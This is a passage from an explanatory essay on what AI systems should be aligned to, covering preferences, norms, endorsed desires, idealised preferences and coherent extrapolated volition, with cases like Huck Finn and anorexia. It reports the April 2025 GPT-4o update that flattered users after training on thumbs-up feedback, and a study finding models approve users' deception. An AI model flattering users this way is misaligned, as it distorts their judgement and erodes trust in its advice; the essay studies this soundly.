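Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a wider theory on similar ideas in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject the preferentist view that preferences can stand in for values. In their view, people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, often on the spot, so a ranking of options leaves out much of what matters to them. They propose that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in how it behaves should negotiate and agree on those standards.

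A good human assistant already works to such standards. She takes Ana's wishes seriously, but she wouldn't open the friend's medical records even if Ana asked her to, because the friend is affected too. A tutor has a different role and should sometimes refuse to give the answer a pupil wants. The aim is for many AI systems to serve people with different values, within limits those people could all accept.

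Developers could keep using much of the existing technology. People who compare two chatbot answers would judge which is better *for an assistant to give*, and developers would treat their ratings as evidence about that standard rather than as desires to satisfy. The negotiation is harder to build. The closest large trial was in 2023, when the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They then trained a language model to follow the principles that had wide support. The model did about as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less social bias.

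The trial showed that developers can use public votes to train a model without making it less capable. But people outside the United States also use chatbots, and voting is a limited form of negotiation because someone who loses every vote has not agreed to anything.

### Doing what is appropriate

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, gave a different account in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They mainly wanted to explain how norms work. On their theory, people usually recognise what kind of situation they are in and what kind of person they are, and then do what such a person would do there. They don't usually calculate which action has the best consequences. For example, Ana might joke at a party and lower her voice at a sickbed without weighing the consequences of either.

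In the theory, a convention is a pattern that people repeat because others have done so before. It becomes a norm when people also enforce it with praise, gossip or punishment. Some norms are explicit, so people can state and argue about them, while others are habits of judgement that nobody has put into words.

What is appropriate for an AI would depend on where it works and for whom. A comedy-writing assistant may say things that a customer-service system should not. Developers would need to tell a system its setting and role, let different communities set different standards, and keep correcting the system as those standards change. Language models suit this approach because they already work by continuing patterns, though a model can continue the wrong pattern if it misreads the situation.

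Leibo and others had tested the part about sanctions in a simulation published in 2022. Artificial agents gathered berries, and one kind was poisonous, but its effects were delayed, which made the danger hard to learn. In some groups, eating the poisonous kind was taboo, and agents earned a reward for punishing anyone who had done it. These groups learned to avoid the poison sooner. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped even more, apparently because it gave the agents extra practice at enforcing rules. Because the experimenters built in the reward for punishing, the study doesn't explain where enforcement comes from. But it does show why an observer can't infer that a rule is useful in itself just because it has survived.

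Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, worked on that study. In *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk for the machine-learning conference ICML, she argued that societies align people by classifying behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable and bringing conduct into line with that classification, rather than by giving everyone the same preferences. When something new makes the classification unclear, courts and legislatures can settle it, as Congress did when aeroplanes began to cross private land. Hadfield proposed training AI to justify its actions in ways that hold up in debate, and developing jury procedures to judge those justifications. Unlike a survey, which only counts objections, a jury can hear them before it decides.

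### Delphi and the crowd's verdict

The best-known attempt to teach a machine moral judgement from surveys is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021. Its results are now dated, but the dispute about them continues. Liwei Jiang and colleagues assembled 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements about everyday situations and trained a language model with 11 billion parameters to predict them. Many of the situations came from Reddit and advice columns, and paid online workers in the United States supplied most of the judgements.

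Delphi could take context into account. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as wrong. In the original paper, human judges accepted 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger model with no special training in moral judgement.

The researchers also put Delphi online, where visitors soon found worse answers. It ranked being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman, and being straight as more acceptable than being gay. When the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked about killing one person to save others, Delphi rated it acceptable to save 100 people but not to save 101.

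Zeerak Talat and colleagues published a critical reply within weeks. They objected that averaging crowd workers' opinions produces a majority view, and that presenting it as a moral verdict confuses what people say with what is right. Jiang and colleagues answered that Delphi was a research prototype that described American opinion and should not advise anyone. They added warnings and retrained the model on some of its failures.

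More recent general-purpose models can give detailed moral advice. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. Delphi's blunders are therefore poor evidence about current systems. Talat's objection still applies to the newer result, because the ratings measure agreement with the people who gave them.

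### Wentworth's case against goodness

Some critics doubt that social rules should have this authority even over people. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) that what people value and what they call good are different things. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's values are the things she yearns for when she imagines them.
2. "Goodness", as people use the word, consists of the messages they spread about what others should value.
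3. The two overlap, especially in love for other people, but they often differ.
4. People mostly can't choose what they yearn for, so telling them to yearn for something else seldom works.
5. Therefore a person should keep the social rules that help her get what she values in the long run, and otherwise follow her values.

Wentworth found his own values by imagining things like a night of dancing or a mathematical theory of how minds work. He learned from parents, teachers and books that being good meant not stealing, obeying authority and not picking his nose. Some of these rules help everyone, but others seem to exist because they make children easier to manage.

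He didn't recommend ignoring the rules. He imagined a man called Albert who ignores them and ends up friendless, broke or in prison. *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button*, a follow-up from the same month, compares goodness to religion, in that a society can keep its laws against theft without accepting everything in the Bible. A reader asked how anyone could pick out the good parts, since whole moral systems compete for followers and a collection of sensible rules might lose.

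The weakest step is from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Ana may be unable to choose what she yearns for, but most norms concern her actions, which she can choose. Another reader tested the first premise with an example much like Ana's. He considers helping sick friends one of his values, but when he imagines shopping for one and leaving the groceries at the door, he feels annoyance and no yearning. If Ana feels the same tonight, the argument gives her no reason to go, except that going may serve something else she yearns for.

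Steven Byrnes objected that Wentworth had left out norms that people make their own. A twelve-year-old girl may love a style of clothing that she picked up from older teenagers and celebrities, which Byrnes called an internalised norm. She rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, which he called a norm she has not internalised. She also arranges her pillows in a way nobody taught her, which he called a private desire. Wentworth's contrast between goodness and values covers only the last two.

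Wentworth replied that the clothes are among the girl's values if imagining them makes her yearn for them. If she is only anxious to be liked, she values being liked. This answer is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up any claim that real values come from inside a person and false ones from society. The distinction is also difficult for a learner to draw. The assistant could look at what Ana does for her friend when nobody else will ever know, though even then she might act from guilt.

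### The sadist, and the other replies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI safety, raised a harder case in the comments. Suppose a sadist gets great pleasure from torturing animals, and everyone has taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth's argument seems to imply that he should obey the rule only as far as doing so lets him torture more animals in the long run.

Wentworth answered that the sadist has practical reasons to hold back, because other people hate what he wants to do and he may want to keep them as friends. He also accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do a lot of it. He thought people resist this conclusion because they want their values to be universally right. When another reader asked about people who gain by harming others, Wentworth said he would wish such a person luck and also try to stop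 him.

A person can take both attitudes without contradiction, but an assistant that works for the sadist has to either help him or refuse. If it serves only his yearning, it will get him animals and hide the cruelty from his friends. The designer can prevent this by adding a limit that doesn't come from the sadist's own desires, such as a norm against cruelty. This shows that Wentworth's account of values can't be the whole target for an AI, though it doesn't refute him, since he was advising people rather than specifying an assistant.

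Dai followed up with *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, which compares philosophy with cryptography. As an intern, he had quickly broken a random number generator that a confident colleague had designed. Cryptographers learn from such episodes not to trust their own inventions, but a philosopher whose theory has an ugly implication can just accept it. Dai therefore wanted safety plans that would have acceptable results whichever plausible theory of morality is true. A designer who took this advice would hesitate to build an AI on yearning alone or on norms alone.

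Another dispute that month was over the phrase "human values". *Don't use the phrase "human values"* asked writers to say whether they meant people's preferences or moral goodness. Wentworth responded in *The Ambiguity of Human Values Is a Feature Not a Bug* that he uses the phrase as a placeholder for something he can't yet define. He conceded that Byrnes's objections were "pretty compelling".

Demski's *In Defense of Goodness* (2025) points out that a person's yearnings are already a compromise between many parts of her brain, and argues that goodness is a similar compromise between people. When Ana says that visiting the sick is good, she expresses a preference, but she also invites others to disagree, which she wouldn't do by saying that she likes cake. Groups use such disagreements to work out what their members can pursue together. Wentworth replied that moral claims spread mostly because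 people repeat them, rather than through bargaining, and that an idea that makes everyone angry may spread very well while leaving everyone worse off.

### When the rules are bad

Some rules fit both descriptions. Wentworth's example of children's obedience looks like a rule that serves those in charge. One of his critics suggested it might be a fair bargain, because adults who expected their children to be unmanageable might decide not to have any. But a child can't negotiate before birth, and a ruler could defend almost any demand by citing a bargain his subjects never had a chance to refuse. An AI that learned norms from what people say in public would have particular trouble telling fair rules from those that serve the powerful, since people who fear punishment also praise the rules.

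Slavery shows how badly wrong a widely accepted norm can be. An AI that learned from the laws, conduct and moral judgements of a slaveholding society would have learned to return people who escaped. It could have met Shah's standard of obeying norms and matched any survey of free citizens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask for agreement from the people affected, which would rule slavery out because enslaved people would not agree to it. But this safeguard works only if enslaved people are counted among those who must agree, and slaveholding societies did not count them.

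Demski answers that groups in conflict should bargain their way into a broader coalition, and that people can regard this as discovering what is good. Dai objected that bargaining depends on power. If Ana doubles her wealth through an investment, she can get a better deal, and if goodness is whatever the bargain produces, her investment has changed what is good. The objection is serious when applied to slavery, because the strongest party can hold out for terms that suit it. Yearning is no safer a guide because, as another of Wentworth's critics noted, people in many times and places found conquest glorious and kept slaves or serfs.

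A norm-following AI could also make bad norms last longer. People have often changed rules by breaking them, sometimes in secret and at first in small numbers. If millions of people relied on an AI that never helped anyone break a rule, such change would be harder. Teaching the AI the latest norms wouldn't solve this, because a new norm doesn't exist until enough people have acted against the old one.

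Groups with different rules run into trouble when they have to share a decision. Countries that drive on different sides of the road coexist easily because they don't. In a reply to Demski, Vladimir Nesov argued that coalitions can avoid conflict without merging their values, just as competing companies can rent space on the same servers without merging their data. On this view, shared norms are mainly boundaries. But boundaries don't help when both groups claim the same thing. If Ana's circle expects her to visit a sick friend and the friend's family believes the sick should be left alone, the assistant can't satisfy both, and the friend may agree with neither.

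A society that condemns homosexuality shows the difference between norms and values most clearly. An assistant that followed that society's norms would refuse to help a gay man meet a partner, and might report him. The condemnation usually doesn't change his attraction but adds shame or loneliness, so the assistant should help him pursue what he yearns for. Wentworth uses the same case to support his argument.

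A commenter asked how Wentworth would treat a heroin addict whose society condemns heroin. The addict yearns for the drug more than for anything else, so on Wentworth's account he is in the same position as the gay man. Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth had said that heroin can overwrite a person's values. He thought people have good reason to avoid this beforehand, but he saw no particular reason, from the changed person's point of view, to undo it afterward. An assistant built on this principle would keep the addict supplied. The commenter thought the two men differ in what they want to want. On this view, the addict who hates his craving is right that he would rather not have it, while the gay man who hates his attraction has a false belief about himself. The commenter did not explain how an observer, or the man himself, could tell these cases apart.

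## Desires that a person endorses

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* gives the best-known account of wanting to want something. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as Ana's desire to scroll or to visit her friend. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt used "the will" to mean the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. If Ana spends the evening scrolling on her phone, her desire to scroll is her will, even if she wishes her desire to visit her friend had moved her instead.

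Frankfurt called a wish like that a second-order volition, because Ana wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on. People can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

### Three addicts

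Frankfurt compared three people addicted to the same drug. He was writing about freedom and did not discuss how to help them, so the last column adds what would follow if a helper counted only endorsed desires.

| Person | Attitude to the craving | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Hates it, and wants his desire to abstain to win | Help him stop |
| Willing addict | Is glad of it, and would try to renew it if it faded | Help him continue |
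| Wanton | Doesn't care which of his desires wins | Has nothing to go on |

All three take the drug, so a helper would have to ask them about the craving or infer their attitude from something else they do, such as locking the drug away.

The rule in the last column works well for Ana. It discounts her urge to pick up the phone, if she dislikes that urge, and counts her wish to be a loyal friend. But Frankfurt thought that animals and very young children are wantons. A hungry baby has no opinion about its hunger, so a helper that counted only endorsed desires would have no reason to feed it. Adults also have many desires they have never examined. Ana has probably never asked herself whether she wants to want soup. A sensible rule would therefore discount the desires a person rejects and still count the unexamined ones.

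The willing addict is a harder case because the drug may have produced his approval as well as his craving. Frankfurt held that it doesn't matter how someone came to identify with a desire. An AI's designer has more reason to care, since an AI can influence what people approve of. If the assistant persuaded Ana that scrolling is good for her, it could then help her scroll on the grounds that she endorses the desire.

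### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire should have special authority. It is itself a desire, so adding it to Ana's conflict only adds another competing desire. Perhaps she wants her loyalty to win because she is afraid of what people will think, and she may dislike that fear too.

If a second-order desire gets its authority from the person's endorsement of it, that endorsement is a third-order desire, which needs the support of a fourth, and so on. If the series never ends, no desire in it gets any authority. If it stops, the person has not endorsed the last desire, and it is unclear why that desire should settle the matter when an unendorsed first-order desire could not. Frankfurt had seen this problem in 1971 and replied that questions about higher orders no longer arise when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire. Watson thought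 this was arbitrary, because Frankfurt had not explained why the person may stop there.

Watson's alternative separates valuing from desiring. He described a squash player who has suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face. The player sees no value in doing this, not even a slight value that other considerations outweigh. According to Watson, a person acts freely when her valuational system, made up of her judgements about what is worth doing, agrees with her motivational system, made up of whatever moves her to act.

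Watson's account also describes deliberation better. When Ana wonders what to do this evening, she usually asks whether she should visit her friend, not which of her desires she would like to be stronger. A learner that followed Watson would look for her judgements about actions. People state such judgements all the time, so they are easier to find than her opinions of her own desires.

But people don't always stand behind what they judge best. Watson conceded in a 1987 paper that someone can fully embrace a course of action while thinking that another would be better. Ana might judge that visiting would be better, stay on the sofa anyway, and feel content about it. It would be odd to say that a foreign impulse kept her there.

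Frankfurt answered the regress more fully in later papers. In 1987 he compared a person who endorses a desire with someone checking a sum. She could keep checking forever, but once she is confident of the answer she has a good reason to stop. In 1992 he added that a person identifies with a desire when she endorses it and is satisfied with that endorsement, meaning she has no inclination to change it. The regress ends there because satisfaction isn't a further desire that needs endorsement.

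People can be satisfied with their desires for bad reasons. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that someone may have no inclination to change because she is exhausted or depressed. An assistant would find it especially hard to tell whether a person has thought the matter through or given up, since people stop complaining in both cases.

### Huckleberry Finn

Frankfurt and Watson disagree about what the reflective part of a person is, but both identify the person with that part. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is theft from Jim's owner. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when he meets two men hunting for escaped slaves, he can't do it. He lies to them and lets them think there is smallpox on the raft. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames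 his own weakness.

On Watson's account, Huck acted on his motives and against his values. Most readers think he did the right thing and think better of him for it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly went further in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). If Huck had let Jim go because he was too lazy to paddle ashore, he would have deserved no credit. But Huck has spent weeks talking with Jim and has come to see him as a person like himself. Arpaly argued that this perception moves him, so he acts for the right reason even though he can't state it and his explicit beliefs contradict it.

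An assistant that always sided with the reflective part of its user would have helped Huck to report Jim. Later in the novel he writes to Jim's owner to tell her where Jim is, and the assistant would have reminded him to post the letter. (He tears it up.)

Someone could defend the reflective part by saying that Huck would approve of his sympathy if he understood slavery better. That may be true, but this defense replaces the desires he endorses with the ones he would endorse under better conditions.

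Arpaly gives a less dramatic example, of a kind that an assistant is more likely to meet. Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless and unhappy, and her reasons are good evidence that the programme doesn't suit her. She never puts that evidence together, and when she leaves on an impulse, she thinks she is being irrational. If Emily had asked an app to keep her studying, it would have treated her restlessness as a distraction, although it was the best information she had about whether the programme suited her.

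Huck and Emily show that a person's judgement can be mistaken, so a learner should treat an unendorsed motive as possible evidence that the person has missed something. This doesn't mean that feelings are generally wiser than judgements. The squash player doesn't endorse his impulse either, and he is right not to act on it.

### Endorsing an ideal that does harm

A person can also endorse something that is destroying her. Someone with anorexia may think that thinness matters more than health, and experience her hunger as a weakness to overcome. She then does not endorse her hunger, and both her higher-order desires and her judgement support her wish to starve. If she is also satisfied with that wish, she meets Frankfurt's later condition.

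In a study published in 2003, the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues interviewed ten young patients with anorexia. Several had a good understanding of their illness and its risks, and scored well on a standard test of competence to make treatment decisions. But some cared much less about death or disability than about staying thin. Patients also disagreed about whether the illness was alien to them or part of who they were. The sample is too small to show how common each attitude is, but it shows that clear reasoning and a wholehearted commitment to starving can occur together.

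An assistant that served this person's endorsed desires would help her plan smaller meals. To justify having it refuse, its designer needs a reason other than endorsement. The designer could argue that the illness has impaired her judgement, which is plausible because starvation affects how people think. The designer could also argue that starving is bad for her whatever she thinks of it, which would mean serving her interests rather than her desires.

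Self-hatred creates a similar problem. Suppose Ana's friend is severely depressed and believes she deserves no help. She still longs for company, but she is ashamed of the longing and asks her own assistant to turn visitors away. Her judgement harms only herself, while Huck's conscience threatened someone else, so a designer who respects people's freedom will be more reluctant to overrule it. The assistant could still tell her that Ana wants to come, and ask her again in the morning.

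These cases explain why the commenter on Wentworth's post had trouble separating the addict who hates his craving from the gay man who hates his attraction. In Frankfurt's terms the two men are the same, since each wants to act on a desire other than the one he hates. Most people who think the addict's real self wants to quit and the gay man's real self is attracted to men must be using some further standard.

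### How people pick out someone's "true self"

*Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, reports three studies of what that standard is. In the first, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed for better or worse. Participants were more likely to say that a change had revealed the person's true self when it was for the better.

The second study used changes that liberals and conservatives judge differently. Participants tended to see the true self in whichever change fitted their political values. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that everyone was responding to the same fact about the people in the stories.

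The third study tested whether people identify the true self with beliefs or with feelings. Some participants read about Mark, who believes that homosexuality is wrong and teaches others to resist their attraction to people of the same sex, but is attracted to men himself. Others read about a Mark who believes that homosexuality is acceptable but has negative feelings about it. Which part of Mark participants chose as his true self depended mainly on which part they agreed with. If they had sided with reflection, as Frankfurt and Watson did, they would have chosen his belief in both versions, and if they had thought that feelings reveal who someone really is, they would have chosen his feeling in both.

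In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found a related pattern in real life when they surveyed 248 relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or motor neurone disease. Relatives were most likely to feel that a patient was no longer the same person when the patient's moral character had changed. Memory loss had much less effect. In 2018 a team that included Newman and Knobe found the belief that people's true selves are good among participants in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and among people with a low opinion of humanity.

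The result is a problem for anyone who labels training data. Suppose a company shows 100 people a conversation between Mark and a chatbot, and asks which reply better serves what Mark really wants. If 80 of them approve of same-sex relationships, and each assumes that the real Mark is the part they agree with, 80 labels will favour the reply that supports his attraction to men. If only 20 approve, 20 labels will. Mark is the same in both cases, so a reward model trained on the labels would learn the labellers' moral views as if they were facts about him.

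The labellers may be right. People today would say that Huck's sympathy for Jim reflects his true self, while most of his neighbours would have said that his conscience did. A company can reduce the confusion by asking labellers separate questions, such as what Mark has said about his own desires and which reply they think is morally better. If it then wants the chatbot to favour Mark's attraction, it can state that rule openly and defend it. It could also ask Mark which desires he endorses.

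### When users rate the answers themselves

Asking users has its own problem, which OpenAI discovered after it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, praising poor ideas, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained the cause in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to ChatGPT's answers. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Before the release, a small test on users had gone well, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers'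 doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had already told its models not to flatter people. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the update as an example of how far a model can depart from its developer's written specification. A thumbs-up records what someone likes when she reads an answer, much as engagement counts record what she clicks. It is weak evidence of whether she would want a chatbot that influences her through flattery.

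Myra Cheng and her colleagues measured that influence in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or a more critical one. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not to.

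People who received flattering replies became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that her friend is asking too much of her, and it flatters her by saying she deserves an evening to herself. She might stay at home, feel that she had thought it over, and give the answer a thumbs-up. Asking her at that point whether she endorses the advice would not expose the problem, because the flattery has already affected her judgement. Asking before the conversation, or a week later, would be a better test, though after a week she may have found reasons to defend what she did.

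### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies now publish documents on how their models should treat the difference between what a user wants in the moment and what matters to her in the longer run. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, lists five things to attend to when helping someone. Immediate desires are the outcomes she wants from this conversation, and final goals are the deeper aims behind her request. Background desiderata are unstated standards she would expect an answer to meet. Autonomy is her right to make decisions about her own life. Wellbeing means Claude should consider her "long-term flourishing" as well as what would benefit her now.

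Anthropic doesn't rank these five or give a formula for combining them. It asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what the person wants and to balance the rest. It also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable when it is the kind that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can simply provide it. But if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills, being given the code may not be in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

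Anthropic adds that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment", and that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It rejects flattery and the encouragement of unhealthy patterns, but it also calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful. To avoid both, it wants Claude to draw on what people have long recognised as being a good presence in someone's life. This is a normative assumption that doesn't come from the user's own desires, and it gives Claude some guidance when she endorses something harmful. It helps less in Huck's case, because his neighbours also had long-established views about how a good friend should advise him.

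OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises support for human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

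According to a passage on immediate wants that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval is no use in cases the user did not foresee. But a model that privately decides what she "really" wants replaces her judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore tells GPT to consider how she might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. She might regret sending an angry email, for example, or see that a choice that is harder now better serves her "deeper commitments". GPT may raise such points to help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made.

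This condition is stricter than Anthropic's test for reliance, under which Claude acts on an estimate of what someone *would* endorse. The practical difference may be small, because Anthropic also tells Claude to respect a user's decisions about her own life. But an estimate can be wrong without the user finding out. OpenAI addresses this by having the model show her the assumption. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it tells her so and lets her correct it. It may adopt a particular point of view if she asks for one, but it shouldn't assume she wants one based on what it thinks she would like to hear.

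These are aims, and the GPT-4o update showed that training can fall far short of them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

One of OpenAI's examples resembles Ana's evening. A user has asked GPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, GPT should ask her once whether she wants to make an exception, and order the cake if she confirms. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it should order them without asking, because her rule was about her own impulses.

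The question gives Ana a chance to act on her second-order volition, but the AI still follows her latest instruction. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or at least make an earlier rule much harder to undo. Many people who struggle with a craving would welcome that. But a lock that held Ana to her rule about cake could also hold someone with an eating disorder to a rule against eating dinner.

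## What a person would want after reflection

After informed reflection, Ana might keep her rule about cake, while someone with an eating disorder might drop a rule against dinner. We could then distinguish the two rules by these idealised preferences, although both people endorse their rules now. Philosophers developed the idea of idealised preferences mostly to explain what makes something good for a person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, illustrates the idea's appeal with his own desires. However thirsty he is, he would stop wanting the liquid in a glass if he learned that it was poison. He might want to see a man hanged until he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. In both cases the new desire seems better than the old one because it is better informed.

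### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, while nobody rewards her or pushes her towards an answer. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process or arise from it. Ana might picture her friend's phone switched off in a drawer, evening after evening, until her urge to check her own phone faded. Her craving for cake would probably survive, since she would still be hungry.

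Some desires that began with a mistake may be so deeply rooted that no amount of reflection removes them. Brandt's test counts those desires as rational, an awkward consequence that he accepted. Several of the anorexia patients whom Jacinta Tan interviewed understood the risks well and still wanted to be thin, so their desire might pass Brandt's test.

Peter Railton treated the informed self as an adviser to the actual self. Under his 1986 definition, quoted in Murphy (1999), a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. Railton's example was Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual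 self to want clear fluids.

The adviser's role matters because informed people don't need the same things as uninformed ones. A fully informed Ana would have no reason to ring her friend to find out how the friend is, but she might well want the real Ana to ring. Murphy notes that Brandt required only established facts, while Railton required full information, which nobody has.

David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) defines a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, which is a second-order desire. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. To find out whether company is a value, Ana would imagine having it and lacking it in as much detail as she could, and notice whether she wanted to want it. Lewis also had to explain who "we" are, because people may be disposed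 to value different things.

Ana's assistant can get different instructions depending on which version it uses. Her craving and her wish to visit might both survive Brandt's test, which would leave them in conflict. Lewis's test might show that friendship and rest are both values. Railton's adviser would know how tired Ana is and how ill her friend is, and could tell her to send the groceries tonight and visit tomorrow.

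### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to all of humanity. An AI would start from a readout or model of people's minds and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

The input is a person's entire psychology, including her drives, emotions, moral opinions and responses to other people's arguments. Yudkowsky wanted all of it because he expected any shorter list to leave out something important. He imagined human motivation as having 245 components. If designers copied only ten of them, even perfectly, the AI would ignore the other 235 and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

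Entering the calculation doesn't guarantee that a desire will affect the result. Yudkowsky's examples mostly involve a man called Fred:

| Change to the person | Example | What may drop out |
|---|---|---|
| He knows more | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B | The request for box A |
| He thinks for longer | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and would find a simpler way in a week | The elaborate plan |
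| He is more the person he wishes he were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody | The wish to kill Steve |
| He decides which desires count | The AI asks whether Fred wants a given desire included | Any desire he would exclude |

Fred's hatred is the hardest to interpret. He says that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI looks into his mind and finds that this is a rationalisation, and that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing. It predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, and that he would be horrified by his plan to kill Steve if he hated less. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

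The same procedure is harder to apply to the gay man who hates his attraction to men, because the definition doesn't specify which change the AI should make first. If the AI first corrects his false beliefs about homosexuality, he will probably keep the attraction and lose the shame. If it first makes him more like the person he now wishes he were, he may lose the attraction.

Yudkowsky named three ways in which extrapolating what a person would want can become unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when small accidents would lead the person to want different things. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when the person would reject a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. They would readily accept a short-distance result, need long education to accept a medium-distance one, and find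 a long-distance one incomprehensible.

He suggested that the AI should heed a warning more readily than a positive demand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might also cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. When there is too much spread or muddle, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

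Yudkowsky meant the whole procedure as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or replace. His views were still changing, and he warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005, but he didn't. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents it as a plan for an extremely advanced AI whose designers are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated target. Ana's assistant is a different kind of system. Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict one another badly and like to interfere. OpenAI has a similar reason for its rule that a model must not treat its prediction of a user's decision as the user's actual decision.

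### One set of facts, many reactions

In a 1988 paper on Brandt, J. David Velleman objected that there is no single way to represent a fact vividly. The same fact can be presented in words, a diagram or a photograph, and each may move the same person differently. The result of Brandt's test can therefore depend on how the facts are presented.

The effect of wording can be large. In an experiment published in 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues gave people equivalent figures on two treatments for lung cancer, surgery and radiation. Of those told how many patients survived, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those told how many died.

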